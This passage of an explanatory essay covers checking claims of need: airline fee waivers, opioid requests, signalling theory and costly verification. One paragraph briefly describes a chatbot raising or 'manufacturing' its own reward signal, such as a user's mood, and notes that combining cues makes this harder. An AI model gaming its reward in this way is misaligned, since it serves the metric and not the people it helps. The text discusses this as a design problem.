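Requiring both checks rather than the first alone prevents 72 false waivers but means refusing another 32 truthful passengers. That is worthwhile only if refusing a truthful passenger does less than 72 ÷ 32 = 2.25 times as much harm as granting a false waiver. Missing a father's last day is surely more than 2.25 times as bad as a false waiver. A false claim made to get opioids or an exception to a safety rule can do much more harm, so requiring both checks may be right in those cases.

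These figures depend on the checks being independent. A sad tone, a detailed story and consistent answers to follow-up questions are not independent, because the same liar supplies all of them and can use a language model to write them. Using several cues can also limit manufacture if the AI cannot influence all of them. For example, a reward that combined a user's mood with how often she had seen her friends would be harder for a chatbot to raise. Checks on sincerity alone do not prevent manufacture.

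Demanding proof before helping is hardest on people in a crisis, who may not be able to get a hospital letter at night. The airline could waive the fee immediately and ask for evidence within a month, which would take a truthful passenger a few minutes. If the fee is 100 euros and the airline catches half the liars, it could charge each one it catches the fee plus a 150-euro penalty. Lying would then cost 125 euros on average, more than paying the fee.

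This remedy follows the idea in signalling theory that honest claims can carry little burden if only false ones are penalised. People can get round it with forged letters, and a grieving passenger who forgets to send her letter will get an undeserved bill. It also works only for help that the giver can take back, and a doctor can't retrieve an opioid once the patient has swallowed it.

When help is useful only to people who need it, they may not have to prove their need. In the Sidney game, offering such help lowers b, the value of the help to a child who isn't needy, until begging is no longer worth the trouble. For example, the airline might offer a free seat on the next flight to the father's town instead of a waiver for any flight. A man who wants to start his holiday early has no use for the seat unless he is going to the same place. But the restriction can exclude people with unusual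 needs, such as a passenger who has to collect her sister from another city on the way.

Every check also risks harming someone in real distress. Someone who finally writes that she can't cope may not write again if she is asked for evidence. A kind reply or a helpline number therefore shouldn't depend on any check. Before giving help that is scarce or dangerous, the AI can ask everyone the same questions, whether they seem calm or upset, so that a request for a booking number doesn't sound like an accusation.
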